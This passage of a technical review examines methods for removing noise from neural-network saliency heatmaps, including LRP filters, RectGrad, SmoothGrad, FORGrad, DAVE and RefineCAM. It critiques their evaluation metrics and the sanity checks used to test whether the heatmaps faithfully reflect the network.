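Only AL2 matched the pattern expected from the stroke study. Image size alone can't explain the difference, since S2 also received enlarged digits. Tjoa and Guan saw somewhat similar trends when they retrained networks from different starting weights, but they did not publish those runs or establish how similar the trends were.

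They concluded that the small networks use spikes to store useful information, and that the spikes in the stroke maps may have been peculiar to that U-Net. The experiment refutes the idea that relevance always becomes less spiky as a network improves. But a rising curve isn't enough to show that the spikes store useful information, because training rewards correct labels whether or not the relevance is spiky. Accuracy and spurious spikes could increase together, for example if more units have positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel.

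Mean power does not reliably indicate spikes. The lower mean includes zeros, so mean power rises when more positions drop to zero relevance, even if no spike grows. Tjoa and Guan describe mean power as insensitive to the overall scale, but that holds only if $t$ changes along with the relevance, and they give no value for $t$. With $t$ fixed at 3, doubling every number in the example above changes the mean power from 20 to 24.

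Mean power also ignores location. Shuffling the values in a layer leaves mean power unchanged, so it can't distinguish a spike on a pen stroke from one in an empty corner. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) make this objection to several common measures of heatmap concentration in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. A map concentrated on the object can receive a similar score to one concentrated on a few noise pixels.

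An intervention would be more informative. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali et al., 2026) reports one on massive activations, which are a few activations far larger than the rest. They appeared in several kinds of network, including a small one trained on MNIST, and emerged late in training. In a GPT-type language model, zeroing the four largest activations cut accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98%, whereas zeroing four random ones left it at 63.67%.

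Activations are not relevance values, but LRP gives larger shares of relevance to larger activations, other things being equal. The result therefore makes it more plausible that some relevance spikes reflect something the network depends on. But a network can depend on a value without using it as information about the input. Fahradyan and colleagues also describe earlier work in which replacing massive activations with their average over many inputs hardly affected performance, which means those activations acted as constants. A relevance spike on such a unit would be neither an error in the network nor evidence about which part of the input mattered.

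*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how early parts of a transformer add extreme values that persist through most of the network, until late parts cancel them with extreme values of the opposite sign. An LRP rule that keeps negative contributions could turn that cancellation into enormous relevance values. Nobody has shown that this happened in the MNIST networks, but a curve of mean power can't rule it out as a third explanation.

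### Amplifying the spikes

Since mean power rose in the small networks, Tjoa and Guan reversed the filter. If a good network has strong spikes, they argued, a half-trained one has spikes that are too weak. Their amplifier multiplies large relevance values by a factor $A$ and leaves the others alone:

$$f_{\alpha,A}(R_i) = \begin{cases} A R_i & \text{if } |R_i|/R_{\max} \ge \alpha \\ R_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

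They set $A = 2$, tried thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, and applied the filter at some layers. They took heatmaps from S1 after 30,000 training steps and from S2 after 10,000, when its mean power was still rising. The amplified maps appeared to have fainter noise outside the digits, particularly in S2. They acknowledged that they judged this improvement only by visual observation.

The amplifier should make the background fainter in any case. In the row 2, −1, 4, 50, 5, 20 from the stroke example, a threshold of 0.5 selects only the 50 and doubles it to 100. Each map is divided by its maximum for display, so the 20 drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the other unselected values also halve. The filter dims weak relevance on the digit as much as weak relevance beside it, regardless of which is noise.

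Results for another method, IDGI, suggest caution about favouring large values. IDGI is a variant of integrated gradients that distributes each change in the score in proportion to the squared gradients, which strengthens the largest ones. Myana and colleagues compared six attribution methods on six image networks and found IDGI consistently the worst at locating the object. They attribute this to a few very large gradient irregularities that the squaring does not filter out.

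Tjoa and Guan also illustrated how one might put a number on the improvement. For one image of a 2, they estimated a mean error of 0.03 with the 0.7 threshold and 0.015 with the 0.5 threshold. To get a reference map, they took the heatmap made with the 0.5 threshold and erased everything outside the digit. They then judged by eye that about 30% of the 0.7 map was wrong, and put these guesses into the error formula:

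$$0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 0.03.$$

The factor of one tenth comes from the display, which used a tenth of the maximum intensity to make faint values visible. The small-error term contributes only 0.00007, so the result depends almost entirely on the visual estimate of the second term.

The arithmetic is also unreliable. The supplement describes the errors in the 0.7 map as having about half the intensity of that display range, but the calculation leaves out the half and gives 0.03. Including it would give 0.015, the same error the main text reports for the supposedly better map. The supplement gives that map's error as 0.15 and calls it the smaller of the two, although 0.15 is five times 0.03. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.015.

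Correcting these slips would not make the comparison valid. Inside the digit, the reference is identical to the 0.5 map, so that map has no error there by construction, and any difference in the 0.7 map counts as error. If the reference had come from the 0.7 map, that map would have had the advantage inside the digit. Outside the digit, the reference is zero, so the dimmer map has the lower error, and the amplifier dims the background automatically. The estimates also compare two amplifier settings with each other, not with the unfiltered heatmap, so they can't show that amplifying helped.

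Setting the background to zero is questionable even for MNIST. A 3 differs from an 8 largely in the blank space on its left side, and a network may well use that space. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that their reference ignores the background, which may be informative in other images.

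## Other ways to remove noise from heatmaps

The pass and clamp filters are based on the assumption that large relevance values are errors, and the amplifier is based on the opposite assumption. Other researchers attribute the noise to irrelevant features, jagged gradients, pooling layers or image patches, and have proposed a different remedy for each. Most of these remedies make heatmaps look cleaner, but fewer researchers have tested whether the removed values misrepresented the network.

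### Irrelevant features that survive the forward pass

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) suspected in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the noise originates in the network's forward pass. If a patch of sky gives a ReLU unit a slightly positive input, the unit passes the signal on, even if the sky has little to do with the class. The gradient then flows back through every active unit, so the sky appears in the heatmap.

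To check this, they outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then switched off the network's activations either on the object or in the background. Switching off object activations reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class more than switching off background activations did. But from looking at feature maps, the network seemed to let both kinds of activation through about equally often. They left the counting to future work.

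Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, filters the gradient at every layer on the way back. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $G_i$ the gradient that arrives there from above. The ordinary gradient passes through whenever $a_i > 0$. RectGrad passes on

$$G_i' = \begin{cases} G_i & \text{if } a_i G_i > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a percentile of the products $a_i G_i$ in that layer. Kim and colleagues mostly used the 98th, so only about 2% of the units in a layer pass anything on. At the input, they multiply the gradient by the pixel values and drop negative results.

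They illustrate the rule with the function $a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ and activations 3, 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying each activation by its coefficient gives 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, RectGrad keeps the second. The third has by far the largest effect, but RectGrad deletes it because it lowers the score, so evidence against the class never appears in the map.

RectGrad does nearly the reverse of the stroke study's pass filter, which deleted the largest values and kept the small ones, but both methods filter every layer for a similar reason. In a large ImageNet network, Kim and colleagues saw weak background values grow as they passed down to the input, and trimming the finished map did not remove them.

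Two retraining tests on CIFAR-10 also compared RectGrad with other methods. Keep and Retrain deletes the pixels that a method ranks lowest, trains new networks on what remains, and adds up the loss of accuracy. RectGrad scored 0.338 (lower is better), against 0.393 for the next-best method and 0.444 for a random ranking. The plain gradient scored 0.446, no better than random. The reverse test, which deletes the top-ranked pixels, separated the methods much less, with RectGrad at 0.539 and the random ranking at 0.556.

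So new networks can do without most of the pixels that RectGrad discards. This doesn't show that the original network didn't use them, because neither test runs that network on the altered images. RectGrad may also share a flaw with guided backpropagation, which partly reconstructs the image regardless of the network's prediction. With $\tau = 0$, RectGrad is guided backpropagation times the input. Kim and colleagues argue that the percentile threshold avoids this problem, and their maps did usually change when a tiny alteration to the image changed the predicted class.

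### Jagged gradients

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps at every border between them. A one-feature function shows why this matters:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x).$$

The score rises steadily with $x$, apart from a ripple that never moves it by more than 0.1. But the gradient is $1 + 10\cos(100x)$, which swings between −9 and 11, so a heatmap of the gradient would mostly show the ripple.

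SmoothGrad, from 2017, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

In the example, noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ multiplies the ripple's part of the gradient by $e^{-12.5}$, or about four millionths, so the average is almost exactly 1.

Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of the network's mean score over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore explains a smoothed version of the network exactly, but whether it also explains the original depends on $\sigma$. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye (2024) proves that stronger smoothing makes maps more stable when the training data change, but less faithful to the original gradient.

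The noisy copies can also fall outside the range of valid images, for instance when noise pushes an almost white pixel beyond white. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), which adjusts the sampling to prevent this, out-of-range samples add noise of their own. It puts the share of such samples at up to 12.6%.

Researchers still routinely use SmoothGrad as a finishing step. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) use it with 50 noisy copies per image to make their heatmaps "more visually appealing". But a heatmap can look better without ranking pixels better. In the Keep and Retrain test, SmoothGrad scored 0.444, the same as random.

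Integrated gradients already averages along its path, but jagged gradients on the way can still spoil the result. Myana and colleagues therefore changed how each step of the path divides credit. Their entropy-regularised integrated gradients (ERIG) computes

$$R_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\big[f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k-1)})\big], \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th point on the path and $g_i$ is the gradient there. The "temperature" $\tau$ controls how evenly the credit spreads. For a given average squared gradient, these weights are the most even ones possible.

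Suppose three features have gradients of 3, 1 and 0. IDGI, the squared-gradient method from the previous section, gives them 90%, 10% and 0% of the credit for the step. ERIG gives them 89%, 6% and 4% with $\tau = 3$, and 40%, 31% and 30% with $\tau = 30$. As $\tau$ grows, the map approaches a uniform grey. Squaring also removes the sign of the gradient, so a feature that lowered the score gets the same credit as one that raised it equally.

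With $\tau = 3$, ERIG's maps overlapped much better with the outlines of objects, scoring 0.162 on ResNet101 against 0.129 for SmoothGrad and 0.078 for integrated gradients. On average over six networks, small changes to the input altered ERIG's maps about 55 times less than those of the next-best method. But ERIG's average lead was only 0.44% on measures that add or remove pixels in ranked order and track the network's response. Those measures come closest to testing faithfulness, so the evidence that ERIG ranks pixels more faithfully is weak.

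### Grids from pooling and patches

Some heatmap noise has a regular pattern. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) studied it with Fourier analysis, which breaks a map down into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies form broad shapes, and high frequencies alternate from one pixel to the next. Averaged over 1,000 images, the maps from gradient methods had more high-frequency content than those from perturbation methods.

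They traced much of it to max-pooling, which shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position of that value. In a two-by-two block, a gradient of 4 becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, whereas average pooling would spread it evenly as 1, 1, 1, 1. Across the image, max-pooling's uneven gradients form a checkerboard. High-frequency content rose sharply at each pooling layer of the network ResNet50, even before training, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced it. This is some of the best causal evidence in the field, because they changed the suspected part and saw the pattern change.

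FORGrad removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. This in effect averages the gradient over neighbouring positions, whereas SmoothGrad averages it over similar images.

To justify deleting the high frequencies, they used the gradient to predict the scores of slightly altered images. The filtered gradient predicted almost as well as the full one, and much better than a shuffled gradient or none. They concluded that the high frequencies carry no information. But if the high frequencies were misleading, removing them should have improved the predictions. The result suggests only that the predictions for these alterations did not depend much on the high frequencies, which would be true for any alteration that varies smoothly across the image.

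Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off for each network and method by trying many values on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the best faithfulness score. This score subtracts a deletion result from an insertion result. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and follows the class probability, which should fall quickly. Insertion adds them to an empty image, and the probability should rise quickly. On 1,280 other images, ResNet50 gave these scores:

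| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The best perturbation method scored 0.41, but took 626 seconds for 100 images, against 48 for filtered SmoothGrad.

Testing on fresh images guards against a cut-off that happens to suit the first set, but not against one that happens to suit the insertion score. Insertion may well favour broad patches, since a network can recognise a connected piece of a dog more easily than the same number of scattered pixels. A second measure, which hides random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the network's score with their attributions, barely changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient after filtering. Muzellec and colleagues discount this measure because random maps with more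 high frequencies score higher on it. This objection is fair, but the insertion score needs the same scrutiny.

The filter helped less with vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and use a mechanism called attention to set how much information each patch takes from the others. The patches leave a grid in the heatmap. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) removes this grid in two steps.

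They first write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$, where the matrix $L(X)$ itself depends on the input $X$. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

$$DF = L(X) + \big(DL(X)\big)X.$$

The first part describes what the layer does to this input. DAVE discards the second part, which describes how the matrix would change if the input changed. For the ripple function at $x = 1$, the score is 0.95, so the effective weight is also 0.95. The full gradient there is 9.6, and nearly all of it comes from the discarded part.

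DAVE then rotates the image by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes the map and rotates it back. Over 50 repetitions, the content of the picture lines up again. The patch grid stayed put while the picture turned, so rotating the maps back smears it out. With $W$ as the product of the layers' matrices and $t$ as the rotation, the final map is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[t^{-1}\,W(t(X + \varepsilon))\big] \odot X,$$

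where $\odot$ multiplies position by position.

The discarded part can matter. In the product $x_1 x_2$, treating $x_1$ as the matrix and $x_2$ as its input gives all the credit to $x_2$. Similarly, a transformer computes its attention weights from the image, so a patch that only redirects attention gets no credit. The averaging lets the weights vary between copies, but DAVE still treats them as fixed within each copy.

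On the transformer DeiT-III, the most important point of DAVE's map fell on the object 65.8% of the time, against 53.8% for the next-best method. On the older ViT-B the gap was small (60.2% against 58.4%), and another method put more of its attribution inside the object's bounding box than DAVE did (80.8% against 78.6%). These scores measure plausibility, since a network may use things outside the box. In a more direct test of faithfulness, Wróbel and colleagues deleted pixels starting with the least important, and the class probability stayed high longer with DAVE's ranking than with any other.

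### Multiplying maps across layers

Class activation maps have the opposite defect: they are smooth but coarse. Layers before the last one offer finer grids but noisier maps. Domeniconi and colleagues attribute the noise to the fact that early layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share. Their method, RefineCAM, enlarges the maps from all layers to the size of the image and multiplies them:

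$$R_l = \prod_{l' \ge l} M_{l'},$$

where $M_{l'}$ is the map at layer $l'$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $l$ is the earliest layer included. A pixel with values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 ends up at 0.65. One with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 ends up at 0.08, so a single layer can veto it. If that layer is wrong, the others cannot bring the pixel back.

They scored the maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a measure of their own, ARCC, which runs from 0 to 1. Here is what RefineCAM did to five kinds of class activation map:

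| Map | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

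RefineCAM made four of the five maps worse on Swin-Tiny, the only transformer in the group, and made Guided GradCAM worse on every network. The scores also vary a lot between images, with standard deviations of about 0.3 in most cells. The starting values come from the shallowest layer, where class activation maps are known to be poor, so the table does not show whether RefineCAM beats the usual map from the last layer.

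### A filter learned from the training data

The remaining correction is for tables of data, such as loan applications. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, assumes that the gradient for a single case mixes directions the model uses consistently with directions peculiar to that case, and treats the latter as noise. The method averages the outer products of the gradients $g_i$ over all $n$ training cases:

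$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top.$$

The eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions in which the model's score tends to vary, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly. AGOP-IxG keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue exceeds 1% of the largest and rebuilds a matrix $M_K$ from them. It then multiplies the new case's gradient $g$ by this matrix, and the result by the difference between each feature and its training average $\bar{x}_j$:

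$$R_j = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\,(g M_K)_j.$$

Katakam tested AGOP-IxG on three artificial tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. In the linear task, each feature's correct attribution is its weight times its distance from the average. In the other two, Katakam computed the correct attributions numerically from the formula that generated the labels. The table compares AGOP-IxG with the best of four other methods. One of them, SHAP, divides the score among the features using a formula from game theory.

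| Task | Rank correlation with the answer | Best rival | Share on irrelevant features | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.707 | 0.696 (LIME) | 0.066 | 0.160 (SHAP) |
| Nonlinear | 0.516 | 0.511 (SHAP) | 0.244 | 0.409 (SHAP) |
| Interactions | 0.534 | 0.466 (SHAP) | 0.402 | 0.496 (SHAP) |

AGOP-IxG is clearly better at ignoring irrelevant features, although it still gave them 40% of the attribution in the hardest task. The gain in ranking is slight in two of the three tasks. On real census data, Katakam ranked the features by average attribution, removed the top ones and retrained. AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods, but the gap was only 0.0065 on a score of about 0.4, so the methods were practically tied.

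A filter built from the average case can fail on an unusual one. Suppose one feature has a gradient of 1 for every applicant, while another has a gradient of 1 for one applicant in 200 and 0 for everyone else. The two features matter equally for that one applicant, but the second eigenvalue falls below the 1% limit, so the filter cuts the second feature's weight to about 0.5% of the first's. If that applicant was refused partly because of the second feature, the filtered explanation would hide that reason.

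### What the yardsticks reward

These scores are hard to compare because they measure different things. The X-ray network that recognises tumours by a small cross makes the differences visible. A correct map for that network has a few sharp pixels on the cross. Here is how the yardsticks would probably judge it against a smooth blob over the tumour, which looks right but is wrong about the network:

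| Yardstick | Correction it supports | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise variance | ERIG | Blob |
| Attribution on the object | RectGrad, ERIG, DAVE | Blob |
| Insertion minus deletion | FORGrad | Cross |
| ARCC | RefineCAM | Cross |
| The rule behind the data | AGOP-IxG | Neither (it expects cross and tissue) |

Myana and colleagues measure noise by sliding a 3×3 filter with rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1) across the heatmap. The filter gives zero wherever the map is flat or slopes evenly. They average the squared results, divide by 36 and take the negative logarithm, so less noisy maps get higher scores. On ResNet101, integrated gradients scored 6.6, SmoothGrad 10.1 and ERIG 16.8.

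If a network uses only one pixel of a 224-by-224 image, the perfect map has a 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. The squared filter results add up to 36, and the score is $\log_{10}(222^2) \approx 4.7$, worse than any of the three. A blank map scores infinity. Raising ERIG's temperature improves the score without limit, even after the map stops distinguishing between features. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise does not guarantee faithfulness and that the measure needs to be used alongside others.

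ARCC is harder to fool, because it is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

ROAD compares the damage from removing the most and the least important pixels, so it depends only on the order of the pixels. Coherency measures whether the map stays the same after the image is masked with it. Complexity is essentially the map's average value, so compact maps score better. With a coherency of 0.8 and a ROAD score of 0.3, reducing complexity from 0.5 to 0.1 raises ARCC from 0.46 to 0.53, even though the pixel order is unchanged.

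Multiplying numbers below 1 makes them smaller, so RefineCAM tends to lower complexity whether or not it finds better pixels. A comparison by Domeniconi and colleagues between the product and the geometric mean happens to isolate this effect. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so both put the pixels in the same order and get the same ROAD score. Yet the product had a higher overall score for four of the five kinds of map, for example 0.63 against 0.57 for GradCAM++. The difference has to come from complexity and coherency, although Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that multiplication filters noise more effectively.

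Compactness may not explain all of RefineCAM's gains, because multiplying can also change the order of the pixels relative to the original map. Separate ROAD scores would show how much of the gain is due to compactness. ARCC agreed with known answers better than other measures on artificial images of shapes, but the comparison between RefineCAM and the original maps uses photographs, which have no known answers.

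Katakam's reference is the only one in the table that is known exactly, but it describes the rule that generated the labels. The networks fitted every training label, including those flipped by random noise, so they must have learned something besides the rule. Some of the attribution on "irrelevant" features may therefore accurately reflect what the networks used. Katakam excludes misclassified cases for this reason, but a network can also classify a case correctly while using an irrelevant feature.

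### Whether the noise is real

All these corrections assume that the scattered values misrepresent the network. The rival view is that the map is noisy because the network responds to scattered pixels. Kim and colleagues tried to refute the rival view by pasting a 10-by-10 square of random pixels into the corner of every CIFAR-10 training image. The square could not help the network tell the classes apart, and accuracy hardly changed. The gradient was still nonzero in the square, so they concluded that gradient maps can misrepresent the network.

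The conclusion doesn't follow. In the version they used for scoring, the square was identical in every image, so nothing in training would have made the network insensitive to other patterns in that corner. Changing those pixels would probably change the score, which is all a nonzero gradient indicates. The experiment shows that the gradient can mark pixels that are useless for the task. It doesn't show whether the network ignores those pixels, which they could have tested by altering the square and running the network again.

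The same paper contains evidence for the rival view. Kim and colleagues used a standard attack to make images that change the network's prediction. The attack raises or lowers each pixel's value by 0.01, depending on the sign of its gradient. It works because the network responds to the fine, scattered pattern in the raw gradient.

Adversarial training, which exposes a network to adversarial attacks while it learns, also produces much cleaner gradient maps under the same attribution method. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If the score is $w^\top x + b$ and an attacker may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst possible change in the score is $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Training against the attacker therefore penalizes every nonzero weight, and weights that don't reduce the loss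 enough to offset the penalty shrink to zero.

They proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the attacks shrink, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises

$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, the first term is the average sum of absolute gradients, and the second penalises complexity. Experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agreed. Even weak attacks during training gave sparser gradients at about the same accuracy. Attacks that limit the total squared change instead of the change per pixel did not have this effect on CIFAR-10, which fits the theory.

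*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) builds on this by combining adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. Such methods change the network and leave the attribution method alone, so they avoid the question of whether a filter distorts the explanation. But the clean map describes the new network, so it isn't evidence that the original network's noisy map was wrong.

VarGrad supports the same conclusion. It uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad, but maps how much the gradient varies between them, which SmoothGrad averages away. In Muzellec and colleagues' test, VarGrad scored 0.36 and SmoothGrad scored 0.23. At least on that score, the gradient's variation is a better guide to which pixels matter than the smoothed gradient is.

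Muzellec and colleagues used an untrained network to show that some of the checkerboard pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training. The pattern is still accurate for tiny changes. If a pixel isn't the largest in its block, changing it slightly doesn't affect the max-pooling output. A bigger change can make it the largest, and then its zero gradient is misleading.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the change. In the ripple function, the raw gradient correctly predicts the effect of moving $x$ by 0.001, but the smoothed gradient is far better at predicting the effect of moving $x$ by 0.5. Neither is noisy or noise-free in itself. Someone worried about adversarial attacks needs the raw map, while someone who wants to know the effect of removing an object needs a map that is accurate for large changes.

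Once the size is fixed, one can use an intervention to choose between two maps. SmoothGrad makes a numerical prediction that can be checked directly. RectGrad and RefineCAM don't, because their maps are not the gradient of any known function, but one can still change the pixels that the raw map marks and the cleaned map drops, and see whether the score moves. Another check is to compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. The two differ in how strongly they respond to scattered pixels, so a correction that makes their maps equally clean has removed a real difference.

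## Why visual inspection cannot settle whether a heatmap is correct

Tjoa and Guan judged their amplified digit heatmaps by eye in the MNIST experiment, but argue in the same paper that such judgements are arbitrary. Experiments by other researchers support that argument, and also show that the usual numerical alternative has problems.

### Reasons found in hindsight

Tjoa and Guan discuss a published heatmap of a handwritten 3 with high relevance around the middle protrusion. Most people would agree that the protrusion makes the digit a 3. But if other 3s produce quite different heatmaps, a viewer can find a reason for each one too. Tjoa and Guan call this hindsight justification, because the viewer knows the prediction first and then looks for a reason in the map.

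A quiz on handwritten digits illustrates this. For one 2, the suggested reading is that the red areas around the open curve support a 2, the blue areas might indicate a 7, and the tail at the bottom right helps to decide for 2. Readers then have to work out from the heatmaps which digits in the figure the network classified correctly. It classified all of them correctly, even those in the last row, where only a few isolated points have high relevance.

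The quiz proves less than it seems to, because anyone who always answers "correct" gets full marks. Another figure in the paper would have made a better quiz, since the network classified five of that figure's seven 2s and two of its seven 5s correctly. Also, a heatmap isn't supposed to reveal whether a prediction is correct. If a network mistakes a 2 for a 7, a faithful map shows what resembled a 7. The quiz does show how easily people can make up a plausible story for a heatmap, so such a story is poor evidence that the map is right.

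Tjoa and Guan propose "conceptual uniformity" as a remedy: heatmaps should consistently assign relevance to the same features, whether inside or outside the object. They leave the exact standard open, but want it to allow for evidence in the background.

If heatmaps were uniform across examples, it would be harder to invent explanations for them after the fact, but a faithful set of heatmaps may not be uniform. Some people write a 2 with a loop and others don't, and a network may use the loop only when there is one. Uniform maps can also be wrong, since a program that traces the outline of every digit would produce them without using the network at all.

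### Randomising the network

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts that SmoothGrad's developers had no ground truth, so they followed earlier work and compared maps visually.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't need a ground truth. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The other shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

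They ran the tests on a large ImageNet network and on small networks for digits and clothing. The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, a class activation map that uses gradients to weight the grids. Randomising the weights hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, or from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

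Integrated gradients and input times gradient still produced maps with a recognisable bird after several blocks of the ImageNet network were given random weights. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Suppose randomising the weights changes a map's values from 3, −2 and 1 to −3, 2 and 1. If the display shows only the size of each value, the two pictures are identical. The rank correlation between the two maps is also 1 if signs are ignored, but it is −1 if they are included.

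The bird remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. In an MNIST image, for example, the background is zero, so the product is zero there and the digit's shape appears in the map even if the gradient is random.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions and involves no training. The results looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps, especially those of guided backpropagation. A small network shows how this can happen. It slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

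$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q} w_{pq}\, a_{i+p,\,j+q},$$

where $p$ and $q$ each run over −1, 0 and 1, and $a$ is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 if it isn't. In a flat part of the image, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The heatmap therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

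### The objection that the task was too easy

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the maps of a trained and an untrained network can be similar because both are right. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit and an untrained one may well respond to it too. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, may have the same problem.

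They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

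Guided backpropagation now produced different maps for trained and untrained networks. In the tasks with two objects, it highlighted the one that mattered.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. But Yona and Greenfeld made their case with example maps, so it also rests on visual inspection. They also accept the principle behind the tests, that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it. They conclude that the tests are too easy to pass to show which of two methods is better.

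More recent results also vary with the setting. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, tested saliency maps for 40 images of apple leaves. After the classifier layer was randomized, SmoothGrad maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 only after several more layers were randomized. In Adebayo and colleagues' earlier test with shuffled labels, however, SmoothGrad maps changed substantially.

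### Why positive-only rules forget the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found a more specific fault in the LRP rule that counts only positive contributions. At each layer, this rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares. Multiplying many such matrices makes the result depend less and less on where the relevance started.

For example, suppose the top layer has one unit for "cat" and one for "dog", and every layer below also has two units. At each step, the first unit passes 60% of its relevance to the first unit below and 40% to the second. The second unit passes on 30% and 70%. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second:

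| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.430, 0.570 | 0.428, 0.572 |

After five layers the two maps are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. The top layers, which decide between cat and dog, can then change only the map's overall scale, and normalising the map for display removes that difference.

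This also happened in real networks. For a picture with a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the image network VGG-16. Maps from guided backpropagation and RectGrad also did not depend on the later layers, even when RectGrad used the 98th-percentile threshold that Kim and colleagues recommended. Convolutions slow the convergence because each unit passes relevance only to nearby positions, but they did not prevent it.

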